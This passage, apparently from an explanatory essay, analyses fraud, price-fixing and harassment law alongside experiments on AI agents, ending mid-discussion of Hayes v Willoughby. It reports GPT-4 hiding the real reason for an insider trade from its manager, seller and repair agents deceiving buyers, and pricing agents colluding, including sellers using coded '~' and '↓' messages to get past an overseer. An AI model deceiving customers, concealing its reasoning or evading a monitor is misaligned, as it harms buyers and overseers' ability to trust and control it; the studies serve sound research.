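Suppose a supplier writes to two customers, "The goods are packed and the lorry is booked." Both statements are true, but customs officers have impounded the goods. One customer doesn't know this and expects a delivery. The other has heard from the customs office, so she takes the message to mean that the goods will leave once the officers release them. The same true message misleads only the first customer, because the second knew about the impoundment. The supplier's messages don't show what either customer knew.

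Silence is usually lawful, and a seller does not normally have to volunteer the weaknesses of what he sells. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court similarly held, unanimously, that pure silence does not breach the securities rule against misleading statements to investors, although a half-truth can. To illustrate the difference, Justice Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them that he had dessert.

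Silence can be fraud when someone has a duty to speak. A lawyer or trustee may have that duty because of their relationship with the client or beneficiary, and so may anyone whose earlier statement has stopped being true. Suppose Ruth's customer will not sign or pay until Thursday, and Ruth's warehouse burns down on Wednesday. If she takes the money without mentioning the fire, the sentence she wrote honestly on Monday can become the basis of a fraud claim. An overseer who read only her messages from Wednesday and Thursday would find no false statement.

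### What must the scheme aim at?

American prosecutors often charge fraud under the federal wire fraud statute. It covers anyone who uses interstate communications, such as email, to carry out a scheme to obtain "money or property by means of false or fraudulent pretenses, representations, or promises". The word "promises" directly covers Neil's case.

Neil's customer could sue him for deceit only if she relied on his email and lost something as a result. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, because the crime is the scheme itself. Neil can therefore be guilty even if the customer doesn't believe him and keeps her money. But the prosecutor must still prove what the scheme was meant to obtain.

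Louis Ciminelli and two associates drafted the requests for proposals for state-funded construction work in Buffalo, New York, so that features peculiar to his company counted as qualifications. The company won a $750 million project. Prosecutors argued that the scheme had deprived the nonprofit organisation awarding the work of valuable information, and that this violated its right to control its own assets. A jury convicted Ciminelli of fraud, and he was sentenced to 28 months in prison. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision upholding his conviction. It held that information useful for making a decision is not property in the traditional sense, and that treating it as property would make almost any deceptive act a potential federal crime.

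Two years later, the Court considered the case of Stamatios Kousisis, who managed projects for a painting company that bid for work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. Bidders had to give part of the work to a small firm majority-owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people. Kousisis falsely told Pennsylvania's transport department that his company would buy about $6.4 million of supplies from such a firm, but the firm only passed on invoices and cheques for a small fee. The department was satisfied with the painting, and Kousisis's company made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

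Kousisis argued that he had not defrauded the department, because it got the full economic benefit of its bargain. In *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), the Court upheld his conviction because a person obtains money even if he gives something of equal value in return, and the statute, unlike the tort of deceit, does not require economic loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) describes the injury in such cases as having spent money in reliance on lies.

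Ciminelli and Kousisis both used deception to win publicly funded construction work, and their cases were more alike than the outcomes suggest. An earlier indictment of Ciminelli had named the contracts as the property he obtained by fraud, but prosecutors then relied only on the information he had withheld. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to let them rely on the contracts again on appeal. As Anscombe observed of actions in general, the same scheme can be described in different ways, here as "winning a contract" or "withholding information". Of the two things at stake, the money and the information, the wire fraud statute protects only the money.

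Getting money must also be an aim of the deception. A supplier who lies and says "Friday" only to end an awkward phone call does not meet this condition, even if the customer pays as a result.

The falsehood must also be material, which roughly means important enough to affect the other person's decision. The U.S. Supreme Court left the exact test open in Kousisis's case, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court rejects injury requirement for mail and wire fraud* calls the law on this point deeply unsettled. The Federal Docket's *Kousisis v. United States (U.S. Supreme Court, May 2025)* reports that Justice Gorsuch criticised the majority for seeming to reject fraud's historic requirement of an injury. The majority's reading fits the statute's words better, but his worry is reasonable. Without a loss requirement, courts must rely much more on materiality to separate crimes from trivial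 lies, and it is still unclear how strict that test is.

### Do AI agents deceive their customers?

An experiment on deception can measure whether an agent's statement was false, whether the agent had information showing it was false, or what the agent was trying to achieve. Measuring one of these may reveal little about the others.

In an early experiment, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio. The agent traded on inside information and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. The inside information was available to the agent when it wrote its report, so the experiment tested more than whether the report was false. GPT-4 is several generations old, and more recent studies have tested later models in markets of agents.

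*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers ran each version of the market five times. In every round, each seller had $18 to spend on production. It chose the true quality of each product and, separately, the quality to advertise. The advertised quality set the price, and buyers discovered the true quality only after paying.

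| True quality | Advertised quality | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | –$4 |

A seller with $18 could make nine low-quality units and earn $54 by advertising them as high-quality, while four high-quality units, advertised honestly, would earn only $16. Buyers could rate sellers, but they bought everything on offer, so a seller that perfectly maximised profit would have misdescribed all its goods.

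The agents did this much less often. In one set of runs with ratings as the only safeguard, low-quality goods labelled as high-quality made up 26.2% of listings, or about 132 units a run. In another such set, the average was about 46 units out of 357, or 13%. Sellers were then able to stake $8 on a high-quality claim, and they lost the stake if the buyer paid $1 to challenge the claim and it proved false. A successful challenge turned the $6 profit into a $2 loss. With this option, misdescribed goods fell to 14 units out of about 462, or 3%.

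This experiment measures unusually well whether a seller knows an advertisement is false, because the seller enters the true and the advertised quality in the same command. It is as if Neil had written "not shipping" in his order book beside his promise to ship on Friday. But the researchers had told the sellers that they could advertise any quality, whatever they produced, and their worked examples included the profit from a false label. They had also warned the buyers that advertisements might mislead. The sellers were arguably in the same position as poker players, whose bluffs are not deceit because the other players have accepted bluffing as part of the game.

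Every round, Lei and colleagues asked the sellers about their plans, outside the market, and made them choose between two answers. Every seller said it would switch to low-quality goods if the current round were the last. That is not necessarily fraud, since a seller can label low-quality goods honestly. In 63.4% of answers, sellers said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews, but that question described every seller as having a fraudulent past, whether or not it had one. When asked what they would do while bad ratings were not yet visible, sellers chose a plan to "act dishonestly" in only 16.2% of answers.

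The answers are better evidence of what an agent will say about an imagined situation than of its purpose in making an actual listing. (Whether an agent can have a purpose at all is a separate question, and *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) proposes formal tests for it.) The paper reporting these answers concludes that the agents exploit weaknesses in reputation systems without explicit instruction. That is true, but the prompts did a good deal to steer them towards it.

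In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, in a market where expert sellers know more than consumers about what the consumers need. Car repair is such a market, because drivers often cannot tell whether their car needs a large or a small repair. In the experiment, four expert agents compete for four consumer agents, and each consumer is equally likely to have a large or a small problem. The large treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while the small one costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer, who has to pay even if the treatment fails.

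Suppose an expert charges 8 for the large treatment and 5 for the small one. If a consumer has a large problem, the expert makes a profit of 2 by treating it honestly. The expert makes 6 by giving the small treatment and charging for the large one, which leaves the problem unsolved.

Each expert learned what was wrong with every consumer and then decided how to treat each one. The percentages below are for 16-round markets in which consumers could not verify the treatment. The ranges depend on whether consumers could recognise an expert from earlier rounds.

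| Expert | Planned to give the small treatment for a large problem |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with no stated objective | 87% to nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise its own payoff | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff | 2% to 6% |
| Human participants in an earlier experiment | 64% to 73% |

The experts had an accurate diagnosis, so they had the information that the small treatment would fail. The study also gives better evidence about purpose than the marketplace experiment. Changing one sentence of the instructions reduced the rate at which the experts chose the wrong treatment from nearly all cases to nearly none, so misunderstanding the treatment was evidently not why they chose it.

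The study did not measure false statements, since the experts told consumers only their prices. A mechanic who charges for a large repair after doing a small one is in effect presenting a false bill, and one who silently hands back the keys may imply that the car is fixed. But the consumers in the experiment knew that experts were free to do this, and the experts had been told in their prompt that they were not legally obliged to solve anyone's problem. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave if told it had such a duty.

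Erlei and Meub also ran markets that lasted only one round. When nothing restricted their choice of treatment or price, experts given no stated objective always planned to undertreat and overcharge. Their prices were so high that no consumer came. A human expert with the same plan would face no claim for deceit, because nobody had relied on him or lost anything. If he had emailed customers in other states promising a proper repair, a prosecutor could still charge him with wire fraud.

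## When do matching prices amount to collusion?

One person can commit fraud or spoofing, but price fixing takes at least two. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels since 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts read all three words as requiring an agreement. Agreeing with a competitor on a price is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, even if nobody ever charges that price, but competitors do not violate section 1 if they arrive at the same price independently, however high it is.

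An overseer can easily see that two prices match. But sellers make agreements with each other, so even a perfect record of what one seller charged may not show that an agreement exists.

### Two coffee shops

Suppose Hana and Luis own the only two shops on an island and sell identical coffee, which costs them $4 a bag. Every day 100 customers buy one bag each from the cheaper shop, or split equally between the shops if the prices match. Each shop can charge only $8 or $10. Each owner's daily profit depends on both prices.

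| | Luis charges $10 | Luis charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hana charges $10 | $300 | $0 |
| Hana charges $8 | $400 | $200 |

If the shops were open for only one day, Hana would do better at $8 whatever Luis charged, and so would he. Both would charge $8 and make $200. But one Monday Hana raises her price to $10 at nine o'clock, Luis does the same at noon, and both prices stay there. Here are three possible explanations:

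- **A secret deal.** They met on Sunday and promised each other to charge $10. They chose different times so that nobody would suspect them.
- **Anticipation.** They have never discussed prices. Hana expected Luis to see the sign in her window and match it. He did, because he expected her to go back to $8 if he undercut her.
- **A cost rise.** The coffee harvest failed, and each bag now costs the shops $8.50. At $8 they would lose 50 cents on every sale.

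Anticipation can keep the price high if the sellers care enough about the future. Suppose a dollar that Luis will earn tomorrow is worth $\delta$ dollars to him today. If he stays at the high price, he makes 300 dollars every day. If he undercuts Hana, he makes 400 today and 200 a day from then on. He will therefore stay at the high price if

$$\frac{300}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 400 + \frac{200\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

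which simplifies to $\delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$. A shopkeeper who expects to be open tomorrow easily meets this condition.

The secret deal depends on the same calculation. No court would enforce Luis's promise, so he could still make an extra $100 by breaking it, and the main thing stopping him is how Hana would respond. The promise mostly helps them settle on a price and reassures each that the other will follow.

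Only the secret deal violates section 1. An overseer who had the wholesaler's invoices could identify the cost rise, but could not tell the secret deal from anticipation by examining either shop's accounts.

### How do courts find an agreement?

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a cinema in suburban Baltimore asked several film distributors for new releases, and all of them refused. Each said that it could earn more by showing its films downtown first. A jury found no conspiracy, and the U.S. Supreme Court let the verdict stand. The Court held that similar behaviour was relevant evidence, but that "conscious parallelism", in which firms knowingly act alike, was not itself an agreement.

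In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), the Court held that to get a conspiracy case to a jury, plaintiffs need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. The plaintiffs claimed that Japanese television makers had conspired for years to sell at a loss in America and drive out their rivals. The Court doubted that the companies would have accepted decades of losses for an uncertain chance of monopoly profits later.

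*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied a related test to the complaint that opens a lawsuit. Customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The Court dismissed the claim because each company had its own reasons not to expand, and the complaint gave no facts that suggested an agreement. This test is difficult for plaintiffs because the best evidence of an agreement is usually in the defendants' emails, which plaintiffs normally cannot demand until the court has allowed the complaint to proceed.

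Since few conspirators sign a contract, courts usually infer an agreement from parallel conduct together with "plus factors", which are circumstances that make independent action a less likely explanation. Courts have no fixed list, but these are common:

- The firms communicated privately about prices shortly before they changed them.
- A firm did something that would have hurt it unless its rivals did the same.
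- Prices rose while costs or demand fell.
- The firms made a sudden and complicated change in the same way at the same time.

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) shows how a court can combine such facts. A Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed their films after their first run. The letter named all eight recipients, so each knew what the others had been asked. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business, but all could gain if they complied together, and they largely did. The Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had agreed, even though there was no evidence that they had spoken to each other.

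Some plus factors are better at ruling out a common cause than at ruling out anticipation. If Hana and Luis had raised their prices while the cost of coffee was falling, the failed harvest could not explain the increases. But Luis could still have matched Hana's price because he feared a price war. Evidence of private communication is usually more useful, because sellers can anticipate each other's reactions without communicating privately.

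### Reading a message on a booking platform

European Union law also forbids "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without reaching a full agreement. A concerted practice requires some form of contact between the firms. Firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, so Luis would be free to match the price in Hana's window.

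The contact can be slight, as the EU's Court of Justice showed in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a shared online booking system called E-TURAS. In 2009 its administrator told them in a message through the system that it would cap online discounts at 3%. The software then applied the cap, although agencies could take extra steps to offer larger discounts. There was no evidence that the agencies had discussed the cap with each other.

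The Court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless it distanced itself by objecting publicly or reporting the plan to the authorities. Other evidence, such as regularly giving larger discounts, might also rebut the presumption. But proof that the administrator had sent the message was not enough to show that an agency had read it. A national court could combine that proof with other consistent evidence to infer that the agency knew of the message, provided the agency had a fair chance to answer.

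Two agencies could therefore receive the same message and apply the same 3% cap, yet only the one that read the message might be liable. A log of opened messages would help to show which agency read it, much as a notice on a bank's counter helps to show what a depositor knew.

### Should anticipation be illegal too?

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, defended the agreement requirement in *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962). In an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, each seller knows that the others will react to its price. Turner argued that a seller who takes these reactions into account behaves as rationally as one with many competitors, and that the law should not treat this as an agreement.

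He also thought courts could not sensibly forbid it. An order to ignore Hana's likely reaction would require Luis to behave irrationally. An order to charge $8 would be easier to follow, but the judge would then have to set the price of coffee and revise it whenever costs changed.

Richard Posner, who later became a federal judge, disagreed in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969). He thought Hana's higher price could be seen as an offer and Luis's matching price as an acceptance, much as people form many ordinary contracts. Luis also had a choice, because he could have stayed at $8. A judge would not need to set his price, because a large enough penalty would make the high price unprofitable. Posner proposed finding such cases with economic evidence, including how prices and profits changed over time.

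Louis Kaplow developed the economic case further in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013). The island's customers pay an extra $200 a day whether Hana and Luis made a promise or merely anticipated each other. Kaplow also pointed out that sellers who find coordination easiest have the least need to talk about it, so looking for communication may turn up the least evidence where high prices are most likely to last.

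Posner and Kaplow seem right that the harm is the same. Turner's worry about remedies is harder to answer, because outside a textbook example nobody knows that the competitive price is $8. A court that inferred collusion from high prices could easily punish the shopkeepers whose costs had risen. (Rules that forbid a result regardless of purpose raise this problem more generally.)

American courts have mostly followed Turner, and Posner himself applied the agreement requirement as a judge. In *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015), customers accused four mobile phone companies of fixing the price of text messages. In an email, a manager at one of the companies had called its price increase collusive. Posner ruled for the companies because the evidence was consistent with tacit collusion, which is coordination without an agreement and does not violate section 1. He asked how a seller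 in a market like this one would decide what to charge if the law forbade tacit collusion.

### Pricing agents that never speak

Hana had to guess how Luis would react, but a pricing program can learn from experience how a rival reacts. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits, one for each price in each situation, and revises the estimates as it gains experience. In the main experiment, two sellers using such programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices both had charged in the previous round. Each table therefore covered 15 × 15 situations and 15 prices, for a total of 3,375 entries.

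The researchers measured how far average profit $\bar\pi$ had moved from the competitive level $\pi^N$ towards the level $\pi^M$ that a monopolist would reach:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}.$$

In a representative setting, $\Delta$ was about 85%. If Hana would earn $200 under competition and $300 under a perfect cartel, a $\Delta$ of 85% means she earns $285. $\Delta$ fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

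High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To check, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price after training. Its rival responded by cutting its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. The programs had learned something very like Luis's reason for not undercutting Hana. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which would take centuries for a firm that changes its prices once a day.

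Large language models need no such practice, because they have already learned much about business from text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own results, and could leave themselves notes, but they could not send each other messages. They settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. When the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, the agents charged less than when it put more stress on profit, but still more than the competitive price.

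According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the experiment suggests that the agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. The paper also presents the results as a reason for regulators to examine an agent's instructions and reasoning as well as its prices.

Such reasoning would be better evidence than most courts get from human sellers, but it could clear a firm as easily as convict it. If Luis's agent had written, "I will match her price because she would punish a cut," the note would support the lawful explanation, because it would show that the high price was deliberate but could be explained without a promise.

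*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested how well such coordination survives changes in the market. Sellers told to value future profits highly settled on prices above the competitive level, while sellers told to care only about the present competed, as the condition on $\delta$ predicts for the two coffee shops. Prices rose by 22% with two patient sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Collusion generally began later and was less robust as the number of sellers grew, even though prices rose most with three.

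When language-model agents faced Q-learning agents, they did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 rounds, and prices stayed near the competitive level. The study's explanation is that the two kinds of program could not interpret each other's price signals. That may be right, but a longer experiment might have ended differently, because 1,000 rounds is a very short time for a Q-learning program, given how long Calvano and colleagues' sellers took to learn.

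### Pricing agents that send messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, trade metal for 30 rounds. Each seller could sell one lot a round. A lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took the midpoint of $90 as the competitive price. In most versions, every seller could send one message a round to all the other sellers, and the instructions did not suggest using the messages to collude.

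The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over ten sessions in each condition, with 95% confidence intervals for the price. With oversight, another agent read the sellers' messages and could restrict them. With urgency, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission a seller that did not keep its profit margins healthy.

| Condition | Average trade price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
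| No messages | $87.71 ($86.18–89.69) | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 ($88.06–92.87) | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 ($85.15–87.30) | $365 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 ($95.84–96.60) | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 ($95.65–96.55) | $450 |

Messages led the sellers to ask for higher prices and coordinate more, based on another model's scoring of their written reasoning. But the average trade price was barely above $90, and the sellers earned less in total than sellers without messages, although the profit ranges overlap. The $90 midpoint is also a debatable benchmark. With five lots for sale and five buyers who each want one, any price between $80 and $100 would match supply to demand, so a price of $96 doesn't by itself show that competition failed.

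Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the urgency results. The chief executive's message ordered every seller to protect its margins, and all five could have held out for high prices by obeying it, without coordinating. The message would then be a common cause, like the failed coffee harvest.

The messages are more incriminating. Sellers told each other their pricing plans and what they thought the others should do. When the overseer limited messages to five characters, some sellers sent "~" or "↓", which the researchers suggest could mean keeping prices steady or lowering them. One seller planned its wording to seem open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

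None of these experiments establishes an agreement in law. In the experiments without messages, the agents watched their competitors' prices and anticipated their reactions, which section 1 permits. The auction comes much closer, because if human sales managers had exchanged such messages and then aligned their prices, a jury could probably infer an agreement, and it would not matter that the scheme earned them little. But section 1 applies to firms and people, and the simulated companies had no managers who knew what their agents were writing. A court would have to decide whether an agent's messages count as its firm's, and the court in *Eturas* did not decide whether a firm is aware of a message that only its software has read.

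### Hotels that bought the same software

Real disputes have so far mostly involved competitors that take pricing advice from the same company. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued several casino hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used Cendyn's pricing software. The software recommended room prices based partly on competitors' public prices, and Cendyn claimed in its marketing that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations.

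The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the hotels in August 2025. According to the opinion, published as FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the hotels had adopted the software one by one between 2004 and about 2014 and remained free to reject its prices. The guests had first claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations, but they dropped that claim on appeal. The court therefore had only each hotel's separate contract with Cendyn to consider. The judges compared these contracts to several hotels hiring the same market research firm, which would leave each hotel with as much reason to compete as before.

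The guests also did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The judges said their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared such data. They did not decide whether giving an outside company binding control over prices restrains trade.

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling exempts shared use of pricing software from the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh a contract's actual effects on competition. The criticism has some merit, because many separate contracts could together weaken competition even if each looks harmless. But the guests' theory was very broad, since it would have required a detailed inquiry whenever competitors hired the same adviser and prices later rose.

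The full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2025. In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to take it, as Arcieri (2026) reported in *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*. The ruling stands, but it binds only the federal courts in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers.

Federal enforcement agencies had argued for a broader view of agreement. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argued that an invitation to act together, followed by conduct that accepts it, can be enough for an agreement even if competitors never deal with each other directly. Competitors could accept such an invitation by signing up with the same software company. This resembles the inference in *Interstate Circuit*, where each distributor knew that the others had received the same letter.

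### Landlords who pooled their data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Its recommendations used confidential information from competing landlords, including signed leases and expected occupancy. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out two claims under section 1, one that the landlords agreed with RealPage to share sensitive data and the other that they agreed to use software designed to align their rents. RealPage and landlords had explained how the software moved prices with the phrase "a rising tide rises all ships", which the department cited as evidence that everyone understood the design. The department also alleged that special rules in the software tended to push rents above the competitive level, and that landlords discussed pricing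 strategies at meetings hosted by RealPage.

The settlement concentrates on what goes into the software and how it works:

- RealPage generally may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data to calculate a rent.
- It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- It may not make it harder for a landlord to reject a recommended rent.
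- If the software limits how far rents can rise, it must limit falls equally, and each landlord must choose the limits individually.

A monitor can check most of these terms by examining data, code and settings, without deciding what any landlord intended. The terms may well make coordination harder, but landlords can still use public rents to anticipate each other's pricing.

A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reported that North Carolina was continuing its own case. In July 2026, Willow Bridge, a property manager, became the fifth defendant to settle with the Justice Department, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's Proposed Settlement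 With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*.

Renters have also sued. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the 41 landlords and managers who will pay the money deny breaking the law, and that the case continues against RealPage, which the settlements do not cover. Because so many defendants have settled, courts have had few chances to decide whether pooling data in this way proves an agreement.

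### What California and New York changed

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Algorithmic Accountability*). Alston & Bird (2025) point out that the law makes no exception for tools that use only public data. The Las Vegas hotels' software would therefore probably fit the definition if the hotels used it in California.

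The law forbids using or distributing an algorithm that fits the definition as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade, so a plaintiff must also prove an agreement. A separate ban, which requires no agreement, covers anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm and coerces another person into adopting its recommended price. The law does not define coercion. A software company that charged landlords a penalty for rejecting its prices would be an obvious target, but one that only asked them to give a reason might not be.

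AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains that a complaint under California's antitrust law no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. Customers who suspected Hana and Luis might then be able to demand their messages, but to win they would still need to prove an agreement. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) calls it an open question whether federal courts will apply the easier standard.

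New York went further, but only for housing. Its law, in effect since 15 December 2025, concerns software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning it collects rental data from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. If a landlord uses such recommendations to set rents "knowingly or with reckless disregard", the law treats this as an unlawful agreement, according to FindLaw's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*. Nobody has to prove that the landlord promised a competitor anything. Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) considers tools that use only one landlord's own data generally safe.

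A prosecutor must still prove the mental element, but might do so with a sales brochure that explains where the software gets its data. A landlord who never read the brochure could still be reckless if he had good reason to suspect that the software used his competitors' data. The law may not survive in its current form. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) reported several lawsuits challenging New York's new pricing laws on constitutional and other grounds.

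Neither state's law would clearly cover sellers like those in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, if each firm trained its own program on public prices. Two firms that independently rent the same language model are a harder case. If both give it their competitors' public prices and ask what to charge, they may be using a common pricing algorithm under California's definition. They would still not be liable without an agreement or coercion, and there would be no agreement if each agent had merely anticipated the other.

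## When do messages become harassment, and access become a crime?

Investigators usually have the messages in a harassment case, because the victim kept them, whereas in a price-fixing case they often lack the messages that would show an agreement. But the same words can be friendly, tiresome or frightening depending on who sent them and what had happened before. Computer break-ins raise a similar problem. A server's log may contain every command an intruder typed, but a security tester hired by the owner would have typed the same ones.

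### Three people send the same text

Every evening for two weeks, Nadia has received three texts that read "Please call me tonight." One is from Priya, an old friend who is trying to plan a holiday with her, and Nadia replies with a joke each time. Another is from Owen, who works for a finance company that Nadia owes £900. The third is from Daniel, her former partner, whom she told in writing in March never to contact her again.

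In England and Wales, the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* makes it both a crime and a civil wrong to harass another person through a course of conduct that one "knows or ought to know" amounts to harassment. Under section 7, a course of conduct against one person must involve conduct on at least two occasions, and speech counts as conduct. Harassment includes alarming someone or causing them distress, but the Act does not define it further. In the UK Supreme Court's *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), Lord Sumption described it as "a persistent and deliberate course of unreasonable and oppressive conduct" that targets a person and causes alarm, fear or distress. The conduct must also be serious enough to deserve criminal punishment.

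All three senders meet the minimum of two occasions, so a program that counted messages would flag all of them or none. Priya is not harassing Nadia, because Nadia enjoys her texts. Daniel very probably is harassing her, even though his wording is polite, because he knows she told him to stop, and fourteen evenings of messages after that would alarm most people. If he had written only once since March, he would not have pursued a course of conduct, however much that text frightened her.

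Owen's case is harder to classify because a creditor has a good reason to get in touch. In the Court of Appeal case *Roberts v Bank of Scotland Plc* (2013), Amanda Roberts had gone slightly over the limits on her accounts. Lord Justice Jackson saw nothing wrong with the bank's decision to telephone her. But the bank's log recorded 547 calls or attempted calls in just over a year. Roberts told the callers that she did not want to talk and wanted the calls to stop. They replied that they would keep ringing until she answered their security questions and discussed her finances.

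The bank argued that its staff had been polite and had good reason to call. It lost and had to pay the customer £7,500, although she owed it more than £10,000. The Housing Rights Service's *Customer awarded damages for harassment by their bank* reports the court's view that a debt does not entitle a creditor to "bombard" the debtor with calls, and that prosecutors could have brought these calls before a criminal court.

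The bank's first call was therefore lawful, but the series of 547 calls was not, and no particular call marks the change. Owen has sent only fourteen texts, and Nadia has not asked him to stop, so he is probably not harassing her. If she asks him to stop tonight, sending the same kind of text tomorrow could be harassment.

### What ought the sender to know?

A person ought to know that his conduct amounts to harassment if a reasonable person "in possession of the same information" would think so. Daniel therefore cannot escape liability by saying he thought his texts were charming. This test resembles negligence because it can apply to someone who never considered how his messages would be received. It is stricter on defendants than negligence under the Model Penal Code, which requires a gross lapse.

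The words "the same information" protect some senders. If Nadia had sent her message in March to a number Daniel no longer used, a reasonable person who knew only what Daniel knew might think she was just slow to answer. An investigator would need to find out what had reached him, much as a prosecutor in a structuring case needs to find out whether a depositor had heard of the bank's report.

In a large organisation, the information may be spread among people who never speak to each other. British Gas sent Lisa Ferguson bills and threats for months after she had left for another supplier. Pinsent Masons' *Debt collection can be harassment* describes how she wrote and telephoned repeatedly. Employees told her the matter was settled, but the letters kept coming. When she sued, British Gas asked the Court of Appeal to throw out the claim, arguing that a computer had generated the letters and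 that she would have to identify an individual who was directing them.

Lord Justice Jacob rejected both arguments in 2009. He said that real people had programmed the computer and entered the data, and that British Gas's system had allowed the letters to go out. As he read the Act, a court should ask whether a reasonable person who knew everything that had passed between the victim and the alleged harasser would see harassment. The court decided only that Ferguson had a case to argue, and British Gas then settled.

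His approach would matter a lot for a company that used an AI agent to chase debts. The agent might start each morning with no memory of earlier conversations, send Nadia one polite reminder and stop. Nothing in that morning's record would look wrong. But if she had complained to the company nine times, the reasonable person would know of all nine complaints, so the company could not improve its position by keeping them from the agent.

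### When does a purpose excuse harassment?

For structuring and spoofing, a bad purpose makes an otherwise ordinary act criminal. Under the 1997 Act, a good purpose can also excuse conduct that would otherwise be harassment. The accused has a defence if he proves that he pursued the conduct to prevent or detect crime, that a law authorised or required it, or that it was reasonable in the circumstances.

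Michael Willoughby relied on the first. From late 2003 he accused Timothy Hayes, who managed the company that had employed him, of fraud, embezzlement and tax evasion. He sent his accusations to the police, a government department and the Official Receiver, the official who investigates failed companies. The Official Receiver estimated exchanging 400 communications with Willoughby. Willoughby did not write to Hayes, but he knew the accusations would reach and distress him.

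The trial judge found that Willoughby sincerely believed in Hayes's guilt and had reasonable grounds for suspicion at the start. Willoughby had said that the companies' bank statements would prove or refute his claims. In June 2007 the Official Receiver told him that an investigation had examined the statements and that they did not support his claims, but he carried on.

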